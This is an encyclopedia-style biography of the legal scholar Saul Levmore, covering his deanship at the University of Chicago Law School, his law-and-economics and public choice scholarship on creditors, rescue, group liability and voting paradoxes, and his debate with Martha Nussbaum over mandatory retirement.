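# Saul Levmore: legal scholar and former dean of the University of Chicago Law School

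## Education, teaching posts and deanship

Saul Levmore, born in New York City in 1953, is an American economist and lawyer who teaches at the University of Chicago Law School and was its dean from 2001 to 2009. He works mainly in law and economics, which studies the incentives and costs that legal rules create. In accident law, for example, a scholar might ask how much care a liability rule will lead drivers to take, and what that care costs them. Much of his writing is also in public choice, which uses economic reasoning to explain how voters, legislators, judges and interest groups make collective decisions. A public choice scholar might ask which laws legislators are likely to pass, given their own aims and the voting procedures they follow.

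In *Saul Levmore*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes Levmore's research as concerned with the "behavioral effects of legal rules". His work is too varied for a much narrower description. He has written on torts, corporate law, comparative law and voting, and later on aging with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and on artificial intelligence with the legal scholar Frank Fagan.

### From economics to law

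Levmore earned his bachelor's degree in 1973 at Columbia, where the economist William Vickrey supervised his thesis, and then began a doctorate in economics at Yale. He had no plan to study law. He told the University of Chicago Law School's alumni magazine, *Law School Record, vol. 48, no. 1 (Fall 2001)*, that he met some law students at Yale, found their conversations interesting and went to the law library to look for a book. He picked up Marvin Chirelstein's textbook *Federal Income Taxation* and found it "the most fascinating, compelling thing I had ever read", though the magazine's writer suspected he was half joking. He applied to Yale Law School, finished his economics PhD in 1978 and his law degree in 1980, and later taught corporate tax.

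Levmore began teaching before he had either degree. His curriculum vitae (Levmore, 2026) lists a part-time lectureship in economics at Yale from 1976 to 1980 and a year as dean of Jonathan Edwards College, one of Yale's undergraduate residences. In 1981 he and Elizabeth Cook published a book on solving puzzles and winning games.

The University of Virginia hired Levmore as an assistant professor of law in 1980, made him a full professor in 1984 and gave him its Brokaw chair in corporate law in 1994. He stayed for eighteen years, with visiting years at Yale (1986–87) and Harvard (1990–91) and shorter visits to Chicago (autumn 1993), Michigan (fall 1997) and Northwestern (spring 1998). The 2001 profile also mentions Toronto, which is not on his own list. He told the magazine that he would probably not have enjoyed legal scholarship a generation earlier, when a professor built a career on one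 subject and wrote twelve-volume treatises about it. He liked taking an idea from one area of law and applying it to another.

Levmore turned down the deanship at Chicago in 1994, while still at Virginia. He joined the faculty in 1998 as William B. Graham Professor of Law, one of several professors the school recruited that year in what its magazine called a "faculty raid". The school had particular appeal for an economist. The Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, credits Chicago's Gary Becker, Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook with making the law and economics movement famous in the 1970s and 1980s.

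### The choice of a dean

Three years after he arrived, the University of Chicago made him the Law School's twelfth dean. It announced the appointment on May 11, 2001, according to its *Saul Levmore* news page, and he took over from the interim dean, Richard Epstein, on July 1.

Cass Sunstein, then a Chicago law professor, chaired the search committee. He told the magazine that Levmore's commitment to teaching and mentoring students was a significant factor in the committee's recommendation, and called him one of the best teachers in the country. He also remarked on Levmore's energy and expected him to make student life "joyful, which is not what the University of Chicago is famous for". The university's president, Don Randel, said the school needed a dean of great academic distinction who could also work with its various constituencies. Both men had just taken part in the appointment and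 were speaking to an alumni magazine, so their comments are not an independent assessment, but they do show what the committee was looking for. Neither man mentioned recruiting or keeping professors, which was the focus of the later criticism.

Less than a week into the job, Levmore spent a day teaching contracts to 68 people who were about to start at law schools around the country. The class was part of a six-day preparatory course unconnected to Chicago. The organizer, Donald Macauley, said that students rated Levmore's first session 4.9 out of 5 and that no other instructor's rating was close. In the tribute *Saul Levmore*, Sara Feinstein, a 2008 graduate, remembered above all his constant questioning. She also reported that he told admitted students at a recruiting weekend that the school would appeal only to a select group.

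### The plans of 2001 and what came of them

Within a week of taking office, Levmore and Emily Buss, the faculty director for academic affairs, asked their colleagues for feedback on three proposed programs. One was a series of colloquia. Tracey Meares, a Chicago professor, had already organized the first, on criminal justice. A core group of scholars from nearby law schools, including Northwestern, Illinois and Indiana, would meet five times between January and May to discuss papers by scholars from further away.

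The second proposal was for faculty volunteers to host discussion groups in their homes. Each group would meet five times on a topic such as five great trials or five controversial Supreme Court nominations, and Levmore hoped that two professors who disagreed would lead it together. This plan almost certainly became the Greenberg Seminars, though the University of Chicago Law School's article about them, *Learning in the Living Room*, does not trace their origin. The seminars also meet five times in professors' homes, normally with two teachers, and carry one credit with no exam or paper. The dates fit too. Amy Gardner, a dean of students who graduated in 2002, said in the article that she wished the seminars had existed when she was a student, and the contents list of the school's *Law School Record* shows a feature on them in spring 2004. Gardner also said that graduating students regularly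 named the seminars among their favorite experiences at the school.

Levmore admitted that the third proposal, the Chicago Initiatives, was the most ambitious. Each initiative would study a public problem for about two years, through conferences, seminars, research papers and visiting scholars, and end with a plan that others could consider or even adopt. His examples included health care, uninsured motorists, campaign finance and immigration. The plan would present its contributors' reasoned view, with room for dissent, and would not commit the Law School. He saw no reason to leave the policy agenda to governments and ideologically committed organizations.

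Two projects of this kind followed. The Chicago Judges Project studied how federal judges behave, and the Foster Care Project looked for legal reforms that would help young people aging out of foster care. The magazine's contents for 2006 include an article called "Improving the Transition to Emancipation", which fits the Foster Care Project, and a faculty book called *Are Judges Political?*, which fits the Chicago Judges Project. The menu on the University of Chicago Law School's *News & Media* page still lists "Chicago Policy Initiatives" under research. The original ambition was to change policy, but whether the projects did so is much harder to establish than that they took place.

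Levmore started the Faculty Blog in 2005 and regularly wrote for it. The blog was not among the 2001 plans, but it had a similar purpose. Professors could try out arguments in public and get replies within hours, whereas a law review article takes months to appear. Individual law professors already had blogs, but Levmore was testing one for a whole faculty. That fall, the alumni magazine ran a headline about whether blogging was changing legal scholarship.

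### Money, buildings and classrooms

The University of Chicago's *Saul Levmore* news page lists Levmore's second five-year term under August 2005 and a $7 million gift from the law firm Kirkland & Ellis under February 2006.

As dean, Levmore chose to renovate the University of Chicago Law School's buildings. The alumni magazine reported the first phase complete in fall 2004. In the school's *Message from the Dean* in spring 2006, Levmore wrote that the classroom wing was done and the school was ready to take bids on the tower that holds the D'Angelo Law Library. Student services would move to the library's third floor, and space once filled with books would become space for students to meet and work. He favored renovation partly because, done well, it would save the school from having to put up a new, more expensive building. The university would pay to replace the school's front fountain,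 which he called a maintenance nightmare, with a shallow reflecting pool.

That message also announced that, from the summer of 2006, the school would give a stipend to any first-year student who worked for four weeks or more in a qualifying public interest job. The stipend could be a forgivable loan. Levmore wrote that the promise was helping admissions before any student had taken it up.

Levmore's best-known decision about classrooms came in April 2008, when the school cut off internet access in some of them to stop students from distracting themselves during class. The Chicago Maroon reported that this brought him both praise and criticism. He also kept Chicago's complicated system of letter grades after Harvard and Stanford had moved to versions of pass/fail. In both cases he accepted some unpopularity with students to protect the classroom. This seems slightly at odds with the promise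 of joy in 2001, although he would probably have denied any conflict.

### Departures and hires

The main complaint about the deanship was that professors left. Reporting his resignation, the Maroon wrote that his tenure had come under criticism "especially when several tenured faculty members left the law school". It named only Sunstein, who had led the search for the school's dean. He had accepted an offer from Harvard and then joined the Obama administration as head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Elizabeth Garrett, later president of Cornell, had left earlier; according to a law school headline, she was on the faculty from 1995 to 2003. Levmore's successor, Michael Schill, came from the deanship of UCLA's law school and had hired professors away from Chicago while he was there.

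However, Levmore told alumni in 2006 of "extraordinary new faculty members", and in 2008 he recruited Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, from the University of Texas. Martha Nussbaum, a colleague and later his co-author, told the Maroon that his greatest achievement was the school's intellectual community, in which professors argued hard across political lines and still respected one another. She partly credited the weekly lunches and workshops he encouraged. Nussbaum and Leiter were not neutral witnesses, but the newspaper did not name any of the critics.

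It is difficult to say how much of the loss was due to Levmore. Harvard could outbid most schools, and Sunstein's move to Washington had nothing to do with who was dean in Chicago. Some at the school also thought it should not try to match every offer, and a school with that policy will lose some people. Geoffrey Stone, a former dean, warned in the Maroon in 2009 that a school which promised recruits whatever Harvard was giving them would "turn into Harvard". A fair verdict would need a full count of arrivals and departures at Chicago and its competitors. The nearest thing to an outside measure is the *U.S. News* ranking, which placed Chicago sixth among American law schools when Schill's appointment was announced, though Levmore thought little of that ranking.

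The welcome for Schill is perhaps stronger evidence. His new colleagues praised him for doubling alumni fundraising at UCLA and hiring well-known professors, and Douglas Baird, another former dean, said the job meant running "a $40-million division of a billion-dollar company". Schill said he would enlarge the faculty. The published reasons for choosing a dean in 2001 had been about teaching, scholarship and the life of the school, but by 2009 people were talking about money and recruitment, no doubt partly because of the recession.

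### Resignation

Levmore announced in an e-mail to students and faculty early in 2009 that he would step down as dean. Above the Law, a legal news site, dated the announcement to February when it reported Schill's appointment that September, and linked to its own earlier story about the resignation. Some later accounts say March, and the Maroon reported only that the e-mail went out on a Tuesday. February is better supported because Above the Law covered the news at the time.

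In the e-mail he wrote that eight years is "about the longest a dean should serve" and that he would stay until 2010 so that the university could look for a successor. He served until December 31, 2009, and Schill took over the next day. If his second term was due to begin when the first ended in mid-2006, he left about eighteen months early.

He declined to list his achievements, writing that such announcements usually count up buildings, campaigns, hires and programs and that he preferred to associate himself with the work of his colleagues and students. Late that year, he gave an exit interview, *Saul Levmore*, to AdmissionsDean, a website for law school applicants. Asked which changes he was proudest of, he answered, "I'll let others decide that." Neither he nor the interviewer mentioned the professors who had left.

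*U.S. News* placed Chicago 47th for the share of its graduates who passed the bar exam, although Levmore said that share was the highest of any top school. The ranking adjusted for the difficulty of each state's exam, and because Illinois had a relatively easy one, Chicago did badly even when every graduate passed. He predicted that the top ten to thirty law schools, except Chicago, would admit more students as soon as they could do so without hurting their rankings, and that the middle tier would then have to cut both tuition and services. He also joked that he had employed two Nobel laureates, the economist Ronald Coase and Barack Obama, who had taught at the school as a senior lecturer.

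### Since the deanship

Levmore went back to full-time teaching, and in 2010 the university changed his title to William B. Graham Distinguished Service Professor. His current courses are torts, business organizations and public choice. His curriculum vitae gives these dates for his main offices and honors outside the posts already described:

| Years | Office or honor |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Alumni Association Teaching Award, University of Virginia |
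| 1995 | Honorary doctorate of laws, Illinois Institute of Technology |
| 1997 | Traynor Award for faculty research, University of Virginia |
| 2000 | Election to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences |
| 2005–06 | President, American Law Deans Association |
| 2005–08 | Trustee, Skadden Foundation, which funds public interest fellowships |
| 2009–11 | Trustee, Law School Admissions Council |
| 2009, 2011, 2016 | Graduating Students Class Award, University of Chicago Law School |
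| 2018–24 | Directing editor, Foundation Press, a publisher of law textbooks |
| 2019–20 | President, American Law and Economics Association |
| 2021–24 | Resident dean of a University of Chicago student residence |

The list of teaching prizes is probably incomplete. The University of Chicago Law School's *Saul Levmore Biography & Images* lists two further awards for teaching excellence from graduating students. Headlines in the University of Chicago's *Meredith Heagney* report student honors in July 2012 and July 2013.

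Profiles of Levmore get his presidency of the American Law and Economics Association, the field's scholarly society, wrong more often than any other office he has held. His University of Chicago Law School faculty page, *Saul Levmore*, still lists him as the current president, years after his term ended.

In the spring of 2026 he returned to Columbia, where he had been an undergraduate, as the Joseph F. Cunningham Visiting Professor in Commercial and Insurance Law, according to Columbia Law School's page *Saul Levmore*. His January 2026 curriculum vitae lists papers in progress on prediction markets, immigration and the taxation of wealth, and a forthcoming book, *Rationality Ever After*, with the legal scholar Ward Farnsworth. Its chapters explain puzzles of choice, such as when to stop searching and accept what is on offer, and why auction winners have so often paid too much. The publisher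 Godine has an author page for him, *Saul Levmore*, probably because of this book, though the page lists no title and the curriculum vitae lists no publisher.

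## Scholarship on torts, corporate law, comparative law and voting

In his articles, Levmore often starts from a legal rule that looks odd and asks how people would behave under a different one. The University of Chicago's list of his publications includes an article on insider trading and contract law, one on permission slips in corporate law and the law of police searches, and one on partnership and marriage. But he keeps returning to one problem, in which several people could do something useful but burdensome and each would prefer to leave it to the others.

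### Who watches the borrower

Levmore (1982), in *Monitors and Freeriders in Commercial and Corporate Settings*, dealt with this problem among lenders. A company usually owes money to several creditors, and some of them take security, a claim on particular property that they can seize and sell ahead of everyone else if the company fails to pay. It is not obvious what the company gains by granting security. The secured lender runs less risk and charges less interest, but the other lenders should charge more because they can now be repaid from that property only after the secured lender. If the two effects cancel out, the company gains nothing from the paperwork.

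Levmore's answer was that security gives one creditor a reason to monitor the borrower. Once a company has borrowed, its owners have some reason to gamble with the money, because they keep the winnings and share the losses with their creditors. Suppose ten banks have each lent a wholesaler $100,000, and an inspector costing $15,000 a year would prevent $50,000 of losses. A bank that hired the inspector would get only $5,000 of the benefit, and the other nine would get the rest without paying, so no bank does it. Now suppose one bank has a claim on the goods in the wholesaler's warehouse and little hope of repayment from anything else. If neglect would take $30,000 off the value of the goods, most of that loss would fall on this bank, so it will pay for the inspector.

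Shareholders have the same difficulty. Someone who owns 1 percent of a company and spends her own money investigating its managers gets only 1 percent of any resulting gain.

Levmore's explanation is weakest when a lender has plenty of collateral, because that lender has the least to fear if the company fails. A bank with a mortgage on valuable land, for example, hardly needs to watch the business. The explanation works better for property that changes from day to day, such as merchandise and unpaid customer bills, because the lender has to keep checking that it is still there. The explanation probably cannot account for all secured lending. In 1994 Levmore returned to the ranking of creditors in an article with the Japanese legal scholar Hideki Kanda.

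### Why distant legal systems agree

In *Rethinking Comparative Law* (1986), Levmore applied the same test, whether a rule changes what anyone does, to legal systems as far back as ancient Babylon. He proposed that legal systems agree on rules that affect behavior and differ on those that don't. Comparative lawyers had mostly explained similar rules by borrowing, conquest or common ancestry.

Levmore expected thieves everywhere to owe at least what they took, because a society that did nothing to deter theft would soon be in trouble. The penalty could still vary: one system might demand double the value and another nine times, perhaps because its terrain makes thieves harder to catch. He knew of no legal system that failed to discourage theft and negligent harm. Even New Zealand discouraged carelessness, in his view, because other rules there penalize it, though its public compensation scheme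 does not rely on lawsuits to deter it.

Rules such as the size of a jury are at the other extreme, since a society could change them without much consequence. More surprisingly, Levmore put the choice between negligence and strict liability, which is central to tort law, in the same group. Under a negligence rule, people pay for the harm they cause only if they were careless, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were.

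Levmore gives the example of a boat owner who can save a $500 boat from certain destruction by tying it to someone else's $400 dock, with a 50 percent chance of destroying the dock. Under negligence he presumably pays nothing, since tying up was reasonable. Under strict liability he faces an expected bill of $200, which is still better than losing the boat, so he ties up under either rule. If the dock is worth $3,000, the expected damage is $1,500, tying up is negligent, and he stays away under both rules. The choice of rule changes only which owner is richer afterwards. Levmore therefore expected some legal systems to choose negligence, others strict liability, and others something in between.

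Levmore accepted that strict liability will probably lead people to build more docks in the long run. Since the choice of rule does eventually affect behavior, the theory has to be about direct effects. That leaves it rather flexible, because anyone who finds a uniform rule can decide afterwards that it must have mattered. To test the theory, an economist would have to decide which rules matter before reading the codes. This is easy for theft and jury size, but much harder for most of private law.

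Levmore preferred ancient codes from places far apart, because modern legal systems have almost certainly influenced one another. But ancient law survives mostly as short descriptions of particular cases, which can be hard to interpret. A rule that a man must pay when he carelessly lets animals trample his neighbor's field might be an example of a general duty, or it might cover only fields. Levmore read such rules as examples, but he admitted that if early lawmakers did not generalize in this way, part of his essay was "a dubious exercise".

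The following year he applied the theory to buyers of stolen goods in *Variety and Uniformity in the Treatment of the Good-Faith Purchaser* (1987). If a thief steals a watch, sells it to someone who pays a fair price and suspects nothing, and then disappears, the law has to choose between two innocent people. Legal systems agree about how to treat the thief, but not about whether the owner or the buyer should keep the watch. The common law generally favors the owner because a seller cannot pass on a better right than he has, though there are many exceptions. French law favors the buyer by treating possession of movable goods as title, but gives the owner three years to reclaim something stolen. Favoring owners gives buyers more reason to ask where goods came from, while favoring buyers gives owners more reason to get better locks. Because it is hard to say which precaution is more useful,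 one might expect legal systems to disagree.

*247 Jurisdictions in the World Get the Good-Faith Purchase Problem Wrong* (2018) coded the law of 247 jurisdictions and found at least 23 variants, with hardly any convergence. This fits Levmore's prediction that the rules would vary, but the study's title suggests a different reading, that there is a better rule and legislators have missed it.

*Rethinking the Laws of Good Faith Purchase* also challenges Levmore's explanation of the variety in legal rules. Under current law, an owner who voluntarily parted with her goods, for example by leaving them with a dishonest dealer, cannot get them back from a good-faith buyer. She then has less reason to search for them, so buyers have less reason to investigate. The article proposes asking whether the owner was negligent. If it is right, the choice of rule does change behavior, and some of the variety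 is error. The variety is now well documented, but Levmore's explanation of it is less secure.

Levmore returned to the subject in *Convergence and Then Downstream Divergence in Torts and Other Law* (2019). He argued that legal systems share many aims and starting points, then diverge in their details in a fairly predictable way. He now associated agreement with laws that are both efficient and "attractive" (roughly, appealing to a shared ethical sense). This makes the theory more plausible, since people punish theft for moral reasons too, but it also adds another adjustable part. In the same journal, Epstein, the former interim dean, credited Levmore with the point that legal systems are likely to differ on second-order matters (*The Necessity of Convergence in Private Law*, 2019). Epstein thought that all successful systems of private law protect marriage, the transfer of property and the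 enforcement of promises, and control private violence.

### Bystanders and silent groups

Legal systems also differ on whether a stranger must help someone in danger. Weinrib (1980) wrote in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue* that there is no such duty throughout the common-law world unless a special relationship links the two people. The rule depends on the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. In the classroom example retold in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?* (2009), an Olympic swimmer watches a baby drown in a puddle and has no legal duty to save it. France and Germany make it a crime to ignore a person in peril when helping would be safe.

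Economic work on rescue began with *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers* (1978), which started from a model of a competitive market in rescue. Levmore's essay *Waiting for Rescue* (1986) was about how affirmative obligations, or duties to act, evolved and the incentives they create.

Those incentives depend heavily on how many people are nearby. With one swimmer at the pool, a court knows whom to blame, and the threat of liability may work. On a beach with fifty people, each can expect someone else to go in. A court that fined all fifty would be punishing 49 people whose help nobody needed. A reward goes to the right person, the one who went in, but somebody has to pay for it. And if the reward grows with the danger, a rescuer has some reason to wait. The problem is much like that of the ten banks, where the benefit of acting goes to someone other than the person who bears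 the burden.

Incentives may have little effect on rescue, which would limit how much an incentive theory can explain. Most people might pull a child out of a puddle regardless of the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's post notes that the no-duty rule is unpopular and that each publicized failure to help predictably brings editorials and television commentary. This reaction is good evidence of public anger, but not of how often strangers fail to help.

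In other cases, people hold back useful information. *Gomorrah to Ybarra and More* (1995) takes the second name in its title from *Ybarra v. Spangard*, a 1944 California case. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He had been under anesthetic and could not know who had hurt him, and the doctors and nurses did not say. The court let him proceed against all of them and left it to them to explain what had happened.

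The size of the threat affects whether anyone will talk. Suppose six people were in the room and the injury cost the patient $60,000. If the court divides the bill, each of them pays $10,000 for staying silent, and a nurse might well prefer paying that to accusing the surgeon she works for. If each must pay the full $60,000, someone will probably talk. If nobody does, the court collects $360,000 for a $60,000 injury. This excess is the "overextraction" in the article's subtitle, and the puzzle is how far courts should use it. Gomorrah is the extreme case, since God destroys the whole city. Levmore published a second article that year on group responsibility in biblical texts and modern law.

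The main objection is that innocent people are penalized. If the group does not know who did it, such threats are also pointless and may produce false accusations.

*Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023) describes prosecutors charging too few people in some cases and too many in others. When an injured child is too young to testify and nobody can tell which adult was responsible, they may charge no one, even though the child remains in danger. After the protests at President Trump's inauguration in January 2017, police arrested more than 200 people, including journalists and medical observers, and prosecutors tried to hold dozens of them responsible for windows that only a few had broken. Levmore's kind of argument fits the first case much better, because two adults in a household are likely to know what happened to the child, while most of a crowd of 200 will have no idea who broke a window.

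### The order of votes

A group trying to make a decision may also have no consistent preference to act on. Suppose three committee members are choosing among A, B and C. The first ranks them A-B-C, the second B-C-A and the third C-A-B.

A beats B by two votes to one, because the first and third members prefer it. B beats C with the votes of the first and second. One would then expect A to beat C, but the second and third members both prefer C. This is the voting paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described in the eighteenth century. Since every option loses to some other option, whoever arranges the votes can pick the winner:

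| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The option that enters last wins every time if everyone votes honestly. In the top row, the first member ends up with C, which she likes least. If she expects this, she can vote for B in the first round even though she prefers A. B then beats C, and she gets her second choice.

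Few meetings visibly cycle like this. In *Parliamentary Law, Majority Decisionmaking, and the Voting Paradox* (1989), Levmore connected the paradox with the rules meetings use for motions and amendments. The teaching text *Complexities of Majority Voting* classes parliamentary voting as a method that uses a sequence of majority votes between pairs of options, as in the table. Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, the manual that many American organizations follow, the meeting first votes on whether to amend a motion and then on whether to adopt it, so the option of doing nothing enters last. If A is the original motion, B the amended one and C doing nothing, the votes follow the top row of the table, and C wins.

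The manual also prevents members from proposing a defeated motion again in the same session, and only someone who voted on the winning side can ask for the vote to be reconsidered. These rules bring the voting to an end without making the members' preferences any more consistent. Because ordinary members propose the motions and amendments, the chair does not have sole control of the order. The rules do create some bias toward leaving things as they are.

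Scholars dispute how often such cycles occur. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that real examples are very rare, and Levmore answered him in a 2005 review, "Public Choice Defended". Cycles are hard to count because if a meeting stops after two votes, its minutes will not show whether a third would have completed a cycle.

In *Ruling Majorities and Reasoning Pluralities* (2002), Levmore extended the idea from meetings to courts. He asked why many appellate courts require a majority for the outcome of a case but accept a plurality, the largest group short of half, for the reasons. He linked the voting rule to the likelihood of cycles. A choice between affirming and reversing cannot produce a cycle because there are only two options. There may be many possible reasons, however, and a majority for one of them might depend on the order in which the judges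 considered them. He combined this with Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and votes independently. The theorem gives a good reason to respect majorities, but a majority produced by the order of voting can easily mislead later courts.

### Laws in small steps

Levmore's 1999 article "Voting Paradoxes and Interest Groups" connected interest groups with the order of votes, which they have good reason to try to influence if it can decide the result. His *Interest Groups and the Problem with Incrementalism* (2010) is about the order in which laws are passed, a subject he later pursued with Frank Fagan. Levmore argued that gradual change, which lawyers usually praise as prudent, can also be a way of defeating opponents one at a time.

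His main example is wheelchair ramps. In it, the law already requires ramps in new buildings, and advocates now want them in all commercial buildings. Owners of older commercial buildings object to the cost and look for allies. Small shop owners might be next, so they have some reason to help. But for now the proposal raises their competitors' costs, and they may do better by staying out. The owners of older buildings had themselves benefited when the first law made new construction more expensive. If the advocates had asked for everything at once, all these owners would have fought together and probably won.

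A group that has lost may even change sides. Once restaurants have to ban smoking, their owners have reason to want the same ban in bars. The problem is worst when compliance is costly to reverse. An owner who has paid for a ramp, for example, gains little from repeal and may prefer that competitors pay for ramps too.

Levmore objected to the idea that a series of small steps will tend to find the best policy. His objection does not mean that ramps or smoking bans are bad policy, and in most of his examples he assumed that nobody knows which policy is best. The usual defense of small steps is that lawmakers learn from each one. He thought this defense rather weak, though he agreed that real learning reduces the problem.

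He was even less confident about remedies. He suggested that the government could compensate the groups it regulates, which might encourage them to form a united front. But almost any law can be described as a step toward something larger, so it is hard to say when compensation is due, and the prospect of payment would encourage more lobbying. He also suggested that lawmakers disclose their full aims at the start and then accept a moratorium on going beyond a stated limit.

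Baker and Biglaiser find a similar strategy in a model of court cases, where a lawyer working for a cause chooses how large a legal change to ask for. The most passionate lawyers ask for small changes, which suggests that a modest request can come from someone with very large aims. This support is not completely independent, since Baker and Biglaiser thank Levmore for comments.

Wansley, in the *Administrative Law Review*, emphasizes the power that business associations already have. They are wealthy and concentrated, and they can accept short-term losses for long-term gains. If such groups unite, they may block a good law as easily as a bad one, and splitting them would then help the public. Levmore's argument that united opposition is an improvement depends on a rough balance between the two sides.

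### Doubts about empirical work

Levmore had serious doubts about the statistical work that now dominates law and economics, even though all these arguments depend on guesses about how people respond to rules. In *The Eventual Decline of Empirical Law and Economics* (2021), he wrote that empirical work alone is suggestive but "should not be taken too seriously". He mostly meant regression, a statistical method for estimating how an outcome varies with one factor while allowing for others. A scholar might compare states with and without a duty to rescue, but the states will differ in many other ways, and the result depends on which of these differences she includes.

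Levmore compared the spread of such mistakes to a virus. Scholars overstate a finding, others copy the method, and newcomers take it up as a way into the field. He expected regression work to lose standing as people questioned its assumptions and failed to replicate its results. He wanted theory and evidence to develop together.

*The Essential Role of Empirical Analysis in Developing Law and Economics Theory*, published in the same volume of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, is more favorable to empirical work. It argues that a model is persuasive only if it accurately describes the choices people have and how they make them, and that theorists need data to learn these things and which predictions fail. Both essays hold that theory needs evidence, but they differ mainly on how far to trust the evidence that law and economics now produces.

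Levmore's own work gives some support to both. His boat and dock example needs no data, but his prediction that countries would disagree about stolen goods is much easier to believe now that someone has gone through the law of 247 jurisdictions.

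## Books and essays with Martha Nussbaum

Levmore has also written for non-lawyers, often with Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who teaches in Chicago's law school and philosophy department. She and the economist Amartya Sen developed the capabilities approach, which judges a society by what its members can do and be.

Levmore and Nussbaum have written one book together, *Aging Thoughtfully* (2017). They also edited three collections of essays, and Levmore wrote a chapter for each. The University of Chicago dates the first, *The Offensive Internet*, to 2011, but Levmore's chapter in it to 2010. The second, *American Guy* (2014), is about masculinity in law and literature. Alison LaCroix joined them as an editor of the third, *Power, Prose, and Purse* (2019), which is about literature and economic change and includes Levmore's chapter "Regulating Greed". He also wrote about Trollope and *Catch-22*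 for collections that Nussbaum edited with other colleagues.

### A book of paired essays

Nussbaum and Levmore (2017) borrowed the format of *Aging Thoughtfully* from Cicero, who in his sixties wrote about old age with his friend Atticus in mind. Nussbaum was 70 and Levmore 64 when the book appeared. Each of its eight chapters contains an essay by Nussbaum and one by Levmore. In the chapter on *King Lear*, for example, Nussbaum writes about a man unprepared to lose control, and Levmore asks whether people who give away their property should expect care or gratitude in return.

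Levmore told the broadcaster KPBS that he and Nussbaum always disagree, and that he thought their first conversation for the book was about mandatory retirement.

### Levmore's case for retirement by contract

The United States has banned mandatory retirement since 1986, with exceptions for a few jobs such as pilot and air traffic controller. Employers generally cannot enforce a retirement age, even one an employee accepted when she took the job. Levmore's essay "Must We Retire?" argues for changing the law.

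Levmore did not want a single national retirement age. In the University of Melbourne's *Why we shouldn't fear old age*, a 2018 podcast with Nussbaum, he gave the example of a bank that offers people jobs on condition that they retire by 71. Anyone who disliked the condition could work somewhere else.

Levmore (2017) began his economic argument in *A Provocative Argument for Mandatory Retirement* with the way firms pay people. He explained that a firm that trains young workers may lose them to competitors that paid for no training, so it promises high pay later to those who stay. Suppose a worker produces $80,000 a year throughout her career, and the firm pays her $60,000 a year from 35 to 50 and $100,000 a year from 50 to 65. Ignoring interest, the underpayment and the overpayment cancel out. If she stays until 75, still earning $100,000 a year, the firm loses $200,000, and more if her work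 has slowed. She has good reason to stay, because another employer would probably pay her less.

The firm could cut her pay as she gets older, but Levmore thought employers rightly fear an age discrimination suit if they do. It could also dismiss her if her work got worse, and one reader of the article objected that the decision should depend on performance, not age. But Levmore said he dislikes systems in which people are always evaluating one another, and with a retirement date in the contract, nobody has to prove that she has declined.

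A worker who accepts low pay at 40 has to trust that the firm will not push her out at 50, when the high pay is due to begin. Age discrimination law gives her some protection, and Levmore's proposal would have to keep it in place until the agreed date. He did write that the freedom to contract should have limits.

His argument about hiring seems stronger. An employer may hesitate to hire a 60-year-old if it fears it can never ask her to leave. It risks less if she can stay for only five or eight years. In *Martha Nussbaum and Saul Levmore want to age wisely*, Lahti and Hämäläinen report his view that strict regulation is especially bad for women who want to start work after raising children.

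The Center for Retirement Research's *Should We Bring Back Mandatory Retirement?* (2013) makes a similar argument. It reported re-employment rates after the Great Recession of 47 percent for people aged 55 to 64 and 62 percent for those aged 20 to 54. In experiments with résumés showing similar skills, employers were much less likely to invite the older applicants to interviews. It is hard to say how much of older applicants' difficulty comes from the ban on mandatory retirement ages, and a retirement clause will help them less if employers are simply prejudiced.

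### Nussbaum's case against it

In her essay "No End in Sight", Nussbaum calls mandatory retirement "one of the great moral evils of our times". She considers it as unjust as discrimination by race or disability, because older people differ enormously in what they can do. She accepts dismissal for cause and incentives to retire early. She also values work for reasons other than pay, since it keeps older people in touch with younger ones who challenge their ideas. She thinks people see themselves differently when they do not expect to be "on the shelf" after a certain birthday.

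Nussbaum was also worried about universities. She expected that if senior humanities professors had to retire, administrators would shrink their departments or rely on short-term contracts, since fewer famous people would be around to object. Hawkins (2019), in a review of *Aging Thoughtfully*, called this argument "somewhat more self-serving" than Levmore's, since Levmore also wanted to keep working but still defended retirement ages. Nussbaum's argument also concerns a small group of workers. She acknowledged that she was mainly discussing work that people find meaningful, and that not everyone can continue for as long as a philosopher can.

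Levmore's main answer to the charge of discrimination was that age differs from race and sex because everyone who lives long enough becomes old. In Helsinki in June 2017, he asked Nussbaum why the driving age did not shock her, since a 14-year-old who could pass every test still may not drive. She replied that youth prepares people for full membership of society, and that abilities vary much more among the old. He said that abilities vary among the young too, and that the young are treated worse because they have less political power.

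The comparison with driving is imperfect, because a 14-year-old only has to wait, while someone who retires at 70 may never work again. But the older person has already had the chance to work. *Age, Time, and Discrimination* develops this point, arguing that it makes little sense to complain of unequal treatment under an age rule that will eventually apply to everyone.

Nussbaum also objected to the voluntary version. The course notes *MODULE 5* (2025) report that she expected contracts to vary, with the most desirable employees avoiding retirement clauses, so that having one would be a mark of lower status. She thought Finns were satisfied with mandatory retirement partly because it applies equally to everyone and partly because people learn to like what they cannot avoid.

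Levmore's fairness argument works best for a universal retirement age, which he did not propose, while his economic argument works best for retirement clauses in contracts. If everyone must stop working at 70, each person faces the same limit over a lifetime. That is no longer true if a well-known surgeon can negotiate her way out of the clause and a clerk cannot. Levmore could reply to this objection that the clerk gets something in exchange, perhaps a job that nobody would otherwise have offered her. That may well be true of a clerk of 60, but it is less convincing for one of 25.

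### The 2017 articles

The article on Next Avenue, a website for older readers, is an excerpt from the book. It proposes only that the law let employers and workers agree on a retirement age, although its title suggests an argument for mandatory retirement.

The University of Chicago credits both Levmore and Nussbaum with "Let's Agree on an Age to Retire", which the *Wall Street Journal* published on September 22, 2017. *Who Gets To Decide When You Should Retire?*, a reply from PSCA, a council of employers that sponsor retirement plans, summarizes two proposals. The first would let employers set a maximum period of employment when they hire someone, which fits the book. The second would take some benefits away from people who kept working past Social Security's normal retirement age. This goes further than freedom of contract because it would put pressure on people who had never agreed to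 retire.

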